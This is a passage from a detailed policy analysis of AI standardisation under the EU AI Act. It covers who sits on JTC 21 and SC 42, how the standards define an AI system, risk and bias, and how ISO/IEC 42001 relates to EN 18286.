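Kilian and colleagues cite a figure of more than 300 experts from JTC 21's website. That figure widens the range to between 26% and 78%, though both ends are extreme cases. The 143 people who mention the committee on LinkedIn are not a random sample of its members. If they were, and the committee had 300 members, the true share would probably lie within about six percentage points of 55%.

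In the same January 2025 reply, the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", although it had no official figures.

JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness then ran its own survey, sending members a questionnaire on 14 March 2025 about their country, gender, past experience and the interest they represented. In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The Commission gave no response rate or breakdown, and the full results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform.

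The two results may differ simply because of how they classify consultants, though the committee could also have changed between January and March. Corporate Europe Observatory groups consultants with companies, but a self-employed consultant who fills in a questionnaire might well choose "independent". If the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn count are moved out of the company group, companies lose their majority, falling from 78 of 143 (55%) to 54 (38%).

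Whether consultants are independent depends on who pays them. Some advise hospitals or small firms. Others, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, work for large companies that want a voice in countries where they have no office. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly, so outsiders cannot tell how many there are of each kind.

Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission to require such declarations, as part of a wider proposal to apply the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and with them much of the necessary expertise. This is a good reason not to adopt all of the rules, but it is not a reason to reject declarations, because a consultant can name a client and stay on the committee. On publishing the committee's composition,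 the Commission said only that someone would first have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

The evidence for an industry majority is firmer at national level, where a few bodies publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the AI committee of AFNOR, the French body, while academics and researchers held 18% and civil society 4%. Of the 89 members of the committee at BSI, the British body, over half came from industry, about a fifth were academics and two represented civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and the list included more branches of Philips than civil-society organisations. These committees decide the positions that national bodies take in European and international votes, so their membership matters at least as much as JTC 21's.

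The LinkedIn count does not support claims that American companies dominate. Kilian and colleagues write that large US technology and consulting companies often make up the majority of participants, but in the count US companies supplied just under a quarter of the 54 corporate members, or about 13 people, and European companies supplied more than half. Even if every consultant worked for an American firm, the US share of the 143 would be about 26%.

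The American presence is concentrated, however. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the committee, as did China's Huawei, while most of the European companies had one. Attendance also varies, and one JTC 21 expert described meetings where they were the only European present.

### Countries and employers in SC 42

National bodies from dozens of countries take part in SC 42, which holds its plenary meetings in different parts of the world. The spring 2025 meeting took place in New Delhi.

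A delegate's nationality is a poor guide to who employs them. SC 42's American chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm in early 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The convenors of its working groups included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. People who had worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that JTC 21 was more diverse and that large technology companies made up nearly all of SC 42.

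No recent count confirms this. The latest ISO figures that Corporate Europe Observatory could find came from a 2004 study of ISO standards in general. In that study, industry and consultants together made up half the participants, and non-governmental organisations made up 3%.

European civil society groups have a second set of meetings to attend at the international committee, SC 42. The four EU-funded groups, known as Annex III organisations after the part of Regulation 1025/2012 that defines them, have a right to take part in CEN and CENELEC but no automatic place at ISO or IEC. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) makes a similar point about weaker European participants in general, who are a smaller part of SC 42's worldwide membership.

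### What it costs to take part

Time is the largest burden of taking part. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed a small number of standards experts and civil-society representatives for *Inclusive AI governance* (2023). Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represents ETUC in JTC 21, estimated that each standard takes two to ten hours of work a month, and the most when the group is working through comments. A standard takes two to five years to develop, and tends to take closer to five in new fields such as AI. At two to ten hours each, following all of JTC 21's roughly 35 projects would take 70 to 350 hours a month, which is between about half a full-time job and more than two.

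Experts cannot easily save time by attending only the important meetings. The interviewees said that experts need to be at nearly every meeting to be taken seriously. National consumer groups have lost their good standing in national committees by missing meetings, and the committees then disregarded their contributions. The workload affects other members too. ETUC reported that JTC 21 issued a paper in March 2025 advising experts on how to manage stress.

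Eligibility rules exclude many groups that could find the time. To become an Annex III organisation, a group needs mandates from organisations in at least two-thirds of EU countries, and the Commission funds only one group for each of the four interests. Fundamental rights are not among these interests, although protecting those rights is one of the AI Act's main aims. A group can instead apply to be a liaison organisation, but it needs member organisations in at least four countries. Fewer than a quarter of the organisations that the Ada Lovelace Institute surveyed met this condition.

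In early 2023 the institute's interviewees could name only one liaison organisation in JTC 21, an auditing group called ForHumanity. Equinet and the children's rights group 5Rights have since become active, and the Commission says that far more experts in law and fundamental rights take part than in its other product-safety work.

The Annex III organisations receive EU money for all their standards work, of which AI is only one part. The European Commission gives these annual averages:

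| Organisation | Interest | Average annual EU grant |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

A Commission evaluation in June 2025 found that these grants cover most of the organisations' costs. But it measured the costs of the work they do, and limited funds also affect how much work they take on. Saint-Aubin told the Ada Lovelace Institute that even the Annex III organisations could not staff every working group. ANEC now has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, while ECOS mostly monitors them.

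Some groups are absent for reasons other than money. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC once asked a coalition of 15 civil-society groups that specialise in AI policy how to reword the AI Act's ambiguous requirements, and received no answers. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress thought few trade unionists knew that standards mattered to their work.

Small companies face similar obstacles. Kilian and colleagues interviewed 23 organisations that build or use AI, with between five and 4,000 staff, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. Only a few were active in AI standardisation. Most of the smaller ones said they were involved "rarely" or "irregularly" because they lacked staff and knowledge, and several thought the process favoured large corporations.

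The study is good evidence of why small AI firms stay away from standards meetings, but weaker evidence of what happens in them, because most of the interviewees did not attend. Its authors also have a stake in the subject. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, and Jäck works for the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst. They recommend later deadlines and more public money to help small firms take part, which would benefit many of the companies that these organisations represent or invest in.

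The interviews show that even when most participants come from industry, they do not represent industry as a whole. For example, a start-up that sells software to schools and the parents of the pupils may both be absent from JTC 21.

### Do seats bring control of the text?

Most members write very little. An official who works in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people there follow the work and at most five write the standards. If other committees are similar, the number of members is a poor measure of influence, which depends more on who has the time to draft and who supplies the text the others work from.

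Large companies have an advantage in standards work. Gornet (2025) interviewed JTC 21 experts for the doctoral thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* and found that those from large companies tend to work in teams. Academics and civil-society experts struggle to find time and money, and many are frustrated with the process. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standards work for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that a draft often begins as an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal AI policy can submit it, and the committee then debates changes to that company's approach.

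Companies also supply many of the editors, who incorporate agreed changes into the draft. JTC 21's dashboard named an editor for seven ISO/IEC standards, and six of those editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. Editors cannot simply ignore the group's decisions, but they often get to choose the wording.

Microsoft employees regularly lead at least three national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's. The rules require the head of a delegation to present the position that the national body has agreed. One JTC 21 expert thought the real influence came from how delegates do this, since they can support a position half-heartedly or ask a question at the right moment. Such influence is hard to prove, and any experienced delegate could use it.

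A company's numbers affect decisions more directly when its employees represent several countries. One anonymous expert had seen people from seven countries voice similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier also recalled an expert defending a comment by a colleague from the same company who represented another country. This could distort the judgement of consensus, because a chair may mistake one company's interest for agreement among several countries, and the membership list does not show the connection.

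Civil-society experts report having little effect on the texts. Saint-Aubin commented on a 60-page standard and found ETUC's suggestions in a single footnote. Giovannini recalled that ANEC contributed to another standard for six years and changed one line. David Filip, a technical expert who takes part in JTC 21, told the Ada Lovelace Institute that industry experts are also lucky to see one to three of their own lines in a finished text. If he is right, ANEC's result does not show that anyone excluded it, but sending more experts helps, because a company with four has four times as many chances to get a line accepted as an organisation with one.

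Annex III organisations hold some of the few posts that matter more than ordinary seats. SBS convenes the working group that wrote EN 18286 and is also responsible for risk management and conformity assessment, and this post may matter more than several seats. But SBS represents small businesses, many of which will sell or use AI systems, not the people those systems assess. ETUC and ANEC lead the task group on inclusiveness, which deals with participation and does not write the standards. No Annex III organisation can vote on the resulting standards.

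Large companies do not always get the standards they want. According to an expert in both committees, American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to serve as the AI Act's quality management standard but could not get the Commission to accept it.

### Does company influence weaken the rules?

The clearest examples come from outside AI. Giovannini told the Ada Lovelace Institute about an international standard on how hot the surfaces of household appliances can get. ANEC presented evidence from burns hospitals that the existing limits were unsafe, but industry representatives preferred to keep them. Giovannini thought this was because safer materials cost more.

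In another case, representatives of Europe's five main lift manufacturers made up most of the group writing a standard for lift buttons. They chose a colour contrast too low for people with poor sight, and the Commission refused to cite the standard. The Commission can therefore catch a weak text, but only if it is a harmonised standard and the law is clear enough to show what is missing.

The evidence on AI is mostly testimony. An expert who worked in both committees said lobbying often kept SC 42's texts to recommendations, because requirements "cost industry a lot of money". Hallensleben also said many stakeholders preferred best practice to enforceable requirements. Neither statement shows how a particular draft changed or who changed it.

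Weak texts can have other causes. Gornet argues that standards bodies keep AI standards general to avoid difficult choices about values, and that technical specialists find the Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confusing. A committee of only academics might also leave the acceptable level of bias undefined. If avoidance is the main cause, more civil-society members would bring more views on bias but would not necessarily make the committee choose between them.

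Small companies worry that the standards will be too demanding, while Corporate Europe Observatory expects them to be too lenient. Providers told Kilian and colleagues that they expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, and legal technology firms estimated €200,000 to €300,000. Several feared that unbalanced committees would produce rules only large companies could afford.

Both sides could be right. Suppose a standard for hiring software requires detailed records of every test for bias but sets no limit on bias. A multinational could assign the paperwork to its compliance department, while a firm of ten people might give up on the product. The records would do little for an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects.

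The European Commission defends industry's central role on the grounds that standards need technical expertise, much of which is in companies, and that companies are the main users of the finished texts. Both arguments are reasonable for a standard on system logs, where a requirement that no engineer can implement would be useless. They are weaker when a committee has to decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable. Engineers can measure error rates, but they have no special authority to say which errors an applicant should have to accept. The need for expertise also does not explain why one company should have several experts on the same committee, or why consultants should not have to name their clients.

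Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, answers critics of JTC 21's slow progress partly by pointing to its membership, which he calls one of the largest and most diverse of any European standards committee in memory. He may well be right, but most European committees write standards for products such as lifts and machinery. JTC 21 needs a wider range of people than they do because it also has to deal with discrimination in hiring and access to public services.

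## Vocabularies: how the definition of a word limits a rule

Suppose a standard requires a provider to assess the risks of its AI system and test the system for bias. The definitions of three terms determine how much the provider must do. If its software is not an "AI system", the requirement does not apply. If "risk" means risk to the company, the provider can comply without considering the effects on anyone else. If "bias" is defined narrowly, the provider has less to test. Some committees argue hard over such definitions, and the IETF's AI Preferences group has spent nearly two years almost entirely on them. Other committees adopt an old definition without much discussion.

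### How a vocabulary standard works

A vocabulary standard collects definitions for other standards to reuse. SC 42's vocabulary standard is ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). About a quarter of its 60 pages are definitions, in seven groups that include data, neural networks and trustworthiness. The rest explains how AI systems work, what stages they go through and who makes and uses them.

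Each defined term has a number, which appears wherever another definition uses the term. An "expert system", for instance, is an "AI system (3.1.4)" that holds human experts' knowledge and infers solutions from it. Readers can replace "AI system" with the text at 3.1.4, so a change to that text affects every definition and standard that relies on it. If SC 42 had defined an AI system as one that learns from data, its other standards would not have covered software built from hand-written rules.

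In an ANSI interview, *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), SC 42's chair, Wael Diab, said that 35 countries voted on the standard at the enquiry stage and that regulators, ethicists and lawyers helped make it alongside engineers. He did not say how many people came from each profession. He thought a common language mattered because even technologists from different fields often misunderstood each other.

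The standard was published in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and some of it is now outdated. It defines "general AI", or AGI, as a type of system that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". Ordinary chatbots now fit that definition, although a note adds that people often reserve the term for systems that can do everything a human can.

The 2022 edition also did not define generative AI, large language models or prompts. SC 42 wrote an amendment to add these terms, and national bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), between August and November 2025. The draft also defines a "foundation model" and describes AI alignment as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values. The European edition is planned for March 2027. The committee began a second amendment on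 26 October 2025, before voting on the first had ended, according to DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025).

### Five definitions of an AI system

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, agreed on a definition of "AI system" in 2019 and revised it in November 2023. OECD's *What is AI?* shows what the revision added and deleted. The European Commission wrote its own definition in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Lawmakers later replaced it with the one in Article 3(1), which SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) quotes in full.

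| | OECD 2019 | Commission 2021 | ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | OECD 2023 | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Software that uses a listed technique | Engineered system | Machine-based system | Machine-based system |
| Objectives | Human-defined | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| What it does | Makes | Generates | Generates | Infers how to generate | Infers how to generate |
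| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Content, predictions, recommendations, decisions | Content, forecasts, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions |
| Effect on surroundings | Influences real or virtual environments | Influences the environments it interacts with | Not mentioned | Can influence physical or virtual environments | Can influence physical or virtual environments |
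| Independence | Varying levels of autonomy | Not mentioned | Varying levels of automation, in a note | Varying autonomy and adaptiveness | Varying levels of autonomy; may adapt after deployment |

The most important difference is the word "infers", which the ISO/IEC 22989 definition does not use. A note adds only that an AI system *can* use AI techniques. Read literally, the definition covers a spreadsheet that recommends when to reorder printer paper. The change in "objectives" matters because a definition limited to human-defined objectives would fit language models less well. Developers train these models to imitate human text, and the OECD points out that the engineers may not know which objectives are implicit in that text.

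The wording also gives some evidence that SC 42 borrowed from the OECD. The OECD's 2019 text described AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The note in ISO/IEC 22989 repeats this but replaces "autonomy" with "automation". The change fits SC 42's vocabulary, in which an autonomous system must be "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside control, and few systems can do that. ISO/IEC 22989 also has an annex that matches its AI system life cycle to the OECD's, so SC 42 was clearly working with OECD material.

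It is harder to tell whether the Commission or SC 42 borrowed from the other. Both list "content" first among a system's outputs, and the rest of their lists differ by one word. The OECD's 2019 definition did not mention content. The Commission published first, but SC 42 was already drafting by then, and the Commission, as a liaison, had access to SC 42's documents.

For the term that sets the AI Act's scope, lawmakers clearly drew mainly on the OECD, which is an organisation of governments and not a standards body. Thirty consecutive words of Article 3(1) in the final Act, more than half of it, are identical to the OECD's 2023 text. Digital Watch's *OECD’s updated AI definition paves the way for EU’s comprehensive AI regulation* reported that the OECD revised its definition expecting the EU to adopt it. The Act's phrase about varying levels of autonomy comes from the 2019 version, which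 the OECD had just reworded. The OECD may have taken the idea of adding "content" in 2023 from ISO/IEC 22989, but it could equally have taken it from the Commission's proposal.

The Act and the ISO standard now use "autonomy" in different senses. A company that applied the standard's meaning to Article 3(1) might conclude that the Act covers almost nothing. The Commission's 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC guards against this by giving the Act's definitions priority.

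### A rule engine and a linear regression

Suppose an employer's software scores job applicants with this formula and rejects anyone who gets less than 60:

score = 20 + 3 × years of experience + 0.5 × test mark

An applicant with four years' experience and a test mark of 60 scores 20 + 12 + 30 = 62 and goes through. The software is a simple hand-written rule engine if a manager chose the numbers, but a linear regression if a computer calculated them by finding the values that best fitted the performance ratings of past employees. Every applicant gets the same result either way if the numbers are the same.

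Both versions are AI systems under ISO/IEC 22989, because both generate decisions for an objective that a person set. The Commission's 2021 proposal would probably have covered both too, since its list of techniques included logic-based and statistical approaches. The OECD's definition covers simple systems and systems with hand-written rules, but the OECD admits that no clear line separates AI from other software. It explains that "infer how to generate outputs" can refer to building a system, when a computer derives a model from data, and that description fits the regression well.

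The AI Act treats the two differently. Its Recital 12, quoted in *AI Act AI system definition and insurance*, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", so the manager's formula is almost certainly outside the Act. A more elaborate rule engine may be inside it. The law firm Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* explains that the Commission's guidelines also count systems that reason from knowledge encoded by people. A program that combines hundreds of medical rules to reach a diagnosis could therefore qualify. It is less clear whether the Act covers a benefits program whose rules trigger one another but only apply the regulations.

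The regression seems to fit the wording of Article 3(1), but the guidelines may exclude it. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), they exclude systems that improve mathematical optimisation or speed up and approximate established methods such as linear and logistic regression. This exclusion may cover only software that helps with a calculation, which would leave a regression that scores people inside the Act, or it may cover any simple regression.

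The Irish Council for Civil Liberties rejects the broad reading. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* argues that the Act covers logistic regression when an authority uses it to decide who is eligible for public assistance. It also finds that the guidelines contradict Recital 12, which describes an AI system's capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing. The guidelines accept that the excluded systems can infer, but still treat them as basic data processing. One sign that a system belongs in the excluded group is many years of use. That is an odd test for a law meant to protect people, because an old method can reject a qualified applicant as easily as a new one.

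The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) do not bind the courts, so judges may have to decide which reading is right. If they choose the broad reading, the provider of the regression will have none of the Act's high-risk duties, and the harmonised standards for those duties will not matter to it. Discrimination and data protection law will still apply.

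### Risk

ISO's general definition of risk, from its risk management guidelines, ISO 31000, is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A note adds that the effect can be positive, negative or both. The definition is also one of ISO's common terms and core definitions, as the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* notes, so committees in many fields use it. In a separate vocabulary, ISO (2022), ISO asks writers to prefer the definitions given there when they discuss risks faced by organisations.

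ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 used the ISO 31000 definition in a 2020 report on trustworthy AI and in two 2022 standards, ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 38507. Its working-group page *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* shows the texts side by side.

Article 3(2) of the AI Act instead defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. SC 42 could have used a similar definition, because ISO/IEC Guide 51, which committees use to write safety standards, has almost the same one. SC 42's 2020 report took its definitions of "harm" and "safety" from Guide 51 but its definition of "risk" from ISO 31000. Guide 51 would not have been enough either, because it limits harm to property, the environment and people's health. The Act also protects fundamental rights, and Guide 51's definition leaves out harms such as an unfair rejection from a job.

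A hypothetical hiring tool illustrates the difference. It handles 10,000 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 200 of them. Complaints cost its owner €50,000 a year, and the tool saves them €400,000.

| | ISO's general definition | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | Effects on the owner's objectives | Harm to people |
| 200 wrongful rejections | Count through the €50,000 in complaints, unless the owner has made fairness an objective | A 2% chance for each applicant of wrongly losing a job opportunity |
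| €400,000 saving | Can count as a positive effect | Has no place |
| Result | A gain of €350,000 | 200 people harmed a year |

The saving can count under ISO's definition because the owner does not know in advance how large it will be. On these figures, each wrongful rejection costs the owner €250, and the tool would pay for itself until that cost reached €2,000.

Suppose recruiters could recheck every rejection for €100,000 a year and correct 150 of the 200 mistakes. If complaints fell in proportion, the owner would save €37,500 on them, so it would refuse on financial grounds alone. Under the Act's definition, the recheck would reduce the probability of harm from 2% to 0.5%. The cost of the recheck might affect which remedy is reasonable, but not the size of the original risk.

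An anonymous expert who worked in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that using ISO's definition in Europe would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". The expert said nobody in SC 42 had challenged the definition until it came up in JTC 21, where it had legal consequences. The European Commission similarly explained that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act because ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act understands it as risk to health, safety and fundamental rights.

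One anonymous witness is weak evidence that nobody objected, and SC 42's minutes are not public. But the published texts fit the account, because the definition did not change between 2020 and 2022. SC 42's members also had ordinary reasons to keep the definition. ISO/IEC standards are expected to use it, and a company managing its own risks voluntarily may well want to weigh gains against losses. The definition became a problem when a law relied on risk assessment to protect people outside the company.

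ISO's defenders have a good answer to the charge that it ignores applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on how to do it. A company can also make fair treatment one of its objectives, in which case the 200 rejections count directly. But a duty to assess an effect is weaker than a duty to reduce it, and the company still chooses its objectives and how much weight to give each one.

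Both meanings of risk are now in use in Europe. In February 2024, CEN and CENELEC adopted SC 42's guidance on AI risk management, which builds on ISO 31000, as a European standard without changes (CEN-CENELEC, *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024*, 2024). JTC 21 is still writing a separate risk management standard for the AI Act. The adopted guidance gives no presumption of conformity with the Act, but a company could easily assume that a European standard on AI risk defines risk as the Act does.

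### Bias and discrimination

In everyday speech bias is a fault, but ISO/IEC 22989 defines it as any "systematic difference in treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. By this definition, a spam filter is biased against spam, and a good hiring tool is biased towards people who can do the job. According to the law firm Michalsons, SC 42's 2021 technical report on bias accepts that a system needs some bias to meet its objectives and calls the rest "unwanted bias". Two ISO/IEC reports from 2020 defined bias differently. SC 42's report on trustworthy AI defined it as favouritism, and a report on testing defined it as the distance between a model's prediction and a "desired fair prediction".

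The neutral sense is convenient for engineers because they can measure a difference before anyone decides whether it is acceptable. *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023) lists SC 42's key terms, including "at-risk group", which means people whom unwanted bias can harm. But a provider cannot identify this group until someone decides which bias is unwanted.

In EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic, such as age or sex, at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify the rule. If 2,000 of the hiring tool's 10,000 applicants are over 55 and they account for 150 of the 200 wrongful rejections, the tool wrongly rejects 7.5% of the older applicants and about 0.6% of the others, a twelvefold difference. An engineer can report this as bias, but a court would also ask whether the employer had a legitimate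 aim and whether it could have achieved it with less harm.

U.S. federal appeals courts disagree on whether a claimant must show that a difference between groups is large enough to matter in practice as well as statistically significant, according to NIST's *Managing Bias in AI* (2022). NIST also warns that disability discrimination differs in critical ways from the kind measured by comparing groups. An employer that refuses to adapt an online test for one blind applicant may break the law without creating a pattern that a bias test would find.

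### What a shared vocabulary makes easier, and what it fixes in place

The main practical benefit of common terms is that people can compare evidence. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) points out that without standards, each provider would have to invent its own way to prove that it meets the law, and assessors could hardly compare one provider's evidence with another's. A shared vocabulary also spares each new committee from defining "training data" or "AI system" again. The benefit extends beyond Europe, because Japan, Australia, Brazil and India have all adopted ISO/IEC 22989 as an identical national standard, according to a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC (2022).

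The same reuse makes a definition hard to change. An ISO/IEC proposal for a standard on the risks of generative AI relied on the definition in the amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 while that amendment was still a draft. Once several standards depend on a term, a committee that wants to correct it has to check how the change affects each of them.

Bisconti and Galisai recommend that European standards import or refer to international clauses where possible, to save time and avoid conflicting rules for companies that operate globally. They also recommend precise European text where the law has no international counterpart. But a clause can look suitable even when the definition of one of its words is not. An instruction to "treat unacceptable risks" would read the same in an ISO standard and a European one, but ISO's definition of risk would let the hiring tool's owner weigh the savings against the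 rejections.

According to StandICT.eu, JTC 21's planned guide to its AI Act standards will include an overview of key terms, which should help readers notice such differences. In the EU, the Act's definitions take priority, but a company elsewhere that follows ISO's definition of risk has such a safeguard only if its own country's law provides one.

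## Management system standards: from ISO/IEC 42001 to the European EN 18286

The two meanings of "risk" clashed most directly over management system standards, which set out how an organisation must plan, run and review its work, but not how well its product must perform. If a bakery is certified to such a standard, for example, its customers know that it has a procedure for checking its ovens and that an auditor found the staff following it, but not whether the bread is good.

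### The models: ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001

ISO published ISO 9001, on quality management, in 1987. A company that follows it adopts a quality policy, sets objectives, writes down how it works, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. The company has to take account of what its customers and the law require, but otherwise it chooses its own level of quality, so makers of cheap and expensive umbrellas can both hold a certificate.

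ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard first published in 2005, requires a company to assess the risks to its information and select controls, such as encryption or staff training. The company then compares its selection with a list of controls in an annex, which has 93 entries in the 2022 edition. It records which controls it has selected, and why it left out any of the others on the list, in a "statement of applicability".

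ISO now gives its management system standards the same main headings and much of the same wording, so a company can run several of them as one system. ISO's survey for 2022 counted about 1.27 million valid certificates for ISO 9001 and about 71,500 for ISO/IEC 27001. Many companies, consultants and auditors therefore already knew the format when SC 42 started work on AI management.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

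Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI systems, from a chatbot developer to a hospital that buys diagnostic software, can adopt ISO/IEC 42001. The organisation first describes its context: its role in relation to AI, who has an interest in what it does, and which of its activities the management system will cover. A bank, for example, could include its fraud detection and leave out its marketing tools.

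Under the leadership requirements, top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. For planning, the organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat those risks, and assess how the systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It must use the results of this impact assessment in the risk assessment. It must also set objectives for its use of AI, and management must approve the risk treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

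The organisation must also provide the necessary staff, skills and documents. It carries out its plans and repeats the assessments at planned intervals or when something significant changes. It monitors the results, audits itself and reports to top management, which reviews the whole system. When it finds it has broken one of its own rules or a requirement of the standard, it must correct the problem and deal with the cause.

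Nearly all these provisions in ISO/IEC 42001 use "shall", which makes them requirements rather than recommendations. But most of the standard's requirements oblige the organisation to have a process and let it decide the content. SC 42 wrote separate guidance, ISO/IEC 42005, for the impact assessment. It covers when to make an assessment, whom to consider, and what to record about the system, its data and its likely benefits and harms.

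The annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine headings, including data, the life cycle of AI systems, information for users, and relations with suppliers. As with information security, the organisation selects controls based on its risk assessment, can add its own, and must justify leaving any out. An auditor can reject a poor justification. For instance, a company that trains its own models would struggle to justify omitting the control on data quality.

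The control on data quality also shows how much discretion adopters have. A company must define and document its requirements for data quality and make sure its data meets them. One company might require its training data to represent every age group in the working population, while another might require only that no fields are blank. Both could satisfy the control if their risk assessments supported their choices.

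### Certificates and the bodies that issue them

An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, since ISO does not certify anyone itself. The certification body normally audits the organisation in two stages. The auditors first read the documents to see whether the system is ready, then interview staff and examine a sample of records to check whether people follow it. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

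Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States, assess whether certification bodies are competent and impartial, using the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI, including what auditors need to know about the technology and how long an audit should take. It was published in July 2025, so certification bodies issued ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without it for the first year and a half.

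Large technology companies were among the early adopters of ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Amazon's covered only four named services, so a customer has to check the scope of a certificate before relying on it. These announcements are a poor guide to overall uptake, because companies that failed an audit or never applied have no reason to publicise it.

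Showing that certification makes AI systems safer is harder still. A proper study would compare the rate of harmful errors, or a similar measure, in the products of certified companies and similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. The closest evidence comes from ISO 9001. In a 2010 study of a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, David Levine and Michael Toffel found that certified companies were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. This suggests that management systems can help a business while doing only a little for the people exposed to its risks. However, the study looked at employees, not customers, and well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification.

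### The dispute over Article 17

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. It must include procedures for design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The Commission first requested a quality management standard in May 2023, when SC 42 was close to finishing ISO/IEC 42001. Some participants, reportedly including American technology companies, wanted JTC 21 to use that international text. Doing so would have let a company with customers on several continents use one system, and JTC 21 would have had one fewer standard to write.

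Opponents objected that ISO/IEC 42001 governs organisations, while the AI Act governs products. This objection is incomplete, because Article 17 of the Act also sets requirements for how an organisation manages its work. EU law on medical devices also relies on an international management system standard, ISO 13485, and the Commission has cited its European edition. But the committee behind ISO 13485 wrote it to help manufacturers meet the legal requirements for their devices, whereas SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001 to help organisations pursue their own objectives.

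According to Adam Leon Smith, the AI Office let it be known in May 2024 that the international standard did not completely match the Act's final wording. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it had ruled out the standard because of both its overall objective and its concept of risk. The objective would still have differed if SC 42 had adopted the Act's definition of risk, because a company could have measured harm to applicants correctly and still treated reducing it as one aim among several.

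Smith gives another reason, concerning the annexed controls. A harmonised standard may not leave providers to make arbitrary decisions, and he counts selecting controls from a list, as in ISO/IEC 42001 and the information security standards, as arbitrary. This is slightly unfair, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to justify each control they omit. But the justification depends on the company's own risk assessment, so two providers with the same product could select different controls, and an authority could not easily tell which of them had complied with the law.

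The dispute reportedly delayed the European standard by more than a year, which is consistent with the dates. JTC 21's project for a new standard was approved in October 2024, 17 months after the Commission's request. The dispute probably accounts for only some of those months, because ISO/IEC 42001 was unpublished for the first seven and the final text of the Act did not appear in the Official Journal until July 2024. Even if the committee had rejected the international standard at once, it would still have had to draft against a changing law.

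ISO/IEC 42001 has nevertheless become a European standard. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a customer guide from the British standards body BSI, refers to it as "BS EN ISO/IEC 42001", where "EN" marks a European edition. Like the European edition of SC 42's risk management guidance, this edition gives no presumption of conformity.

### What EN 18286 requires

On first reading, EN 18286 resembles earlier management system standards. The enquiry draft of October 2025, which iTeh Standards reproduces in part, takes many of its definitions from ISO's shared wording for management systems, and its annexes match its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Like both standards, it requires a policy, objectives, competent staff, documents and reviews.

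The main change is the meaning of "quality". The draft defines it as the "set of characteristics of an object that fulfils regulatory requirements". According to a note, this differs from ISO 9001, where quality includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, an unlawful product has a quality problem even if customers are delighted with it. Smith writes that this definition surprises many people who have not worked with regulatory management systems.

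The provider must first list the legal requirements that apply to its AI systems and keep the list under review. Taking these requirements into account, it decides which systems the management system covers and writes a compliance strategy. The strategy must address the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as well as data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

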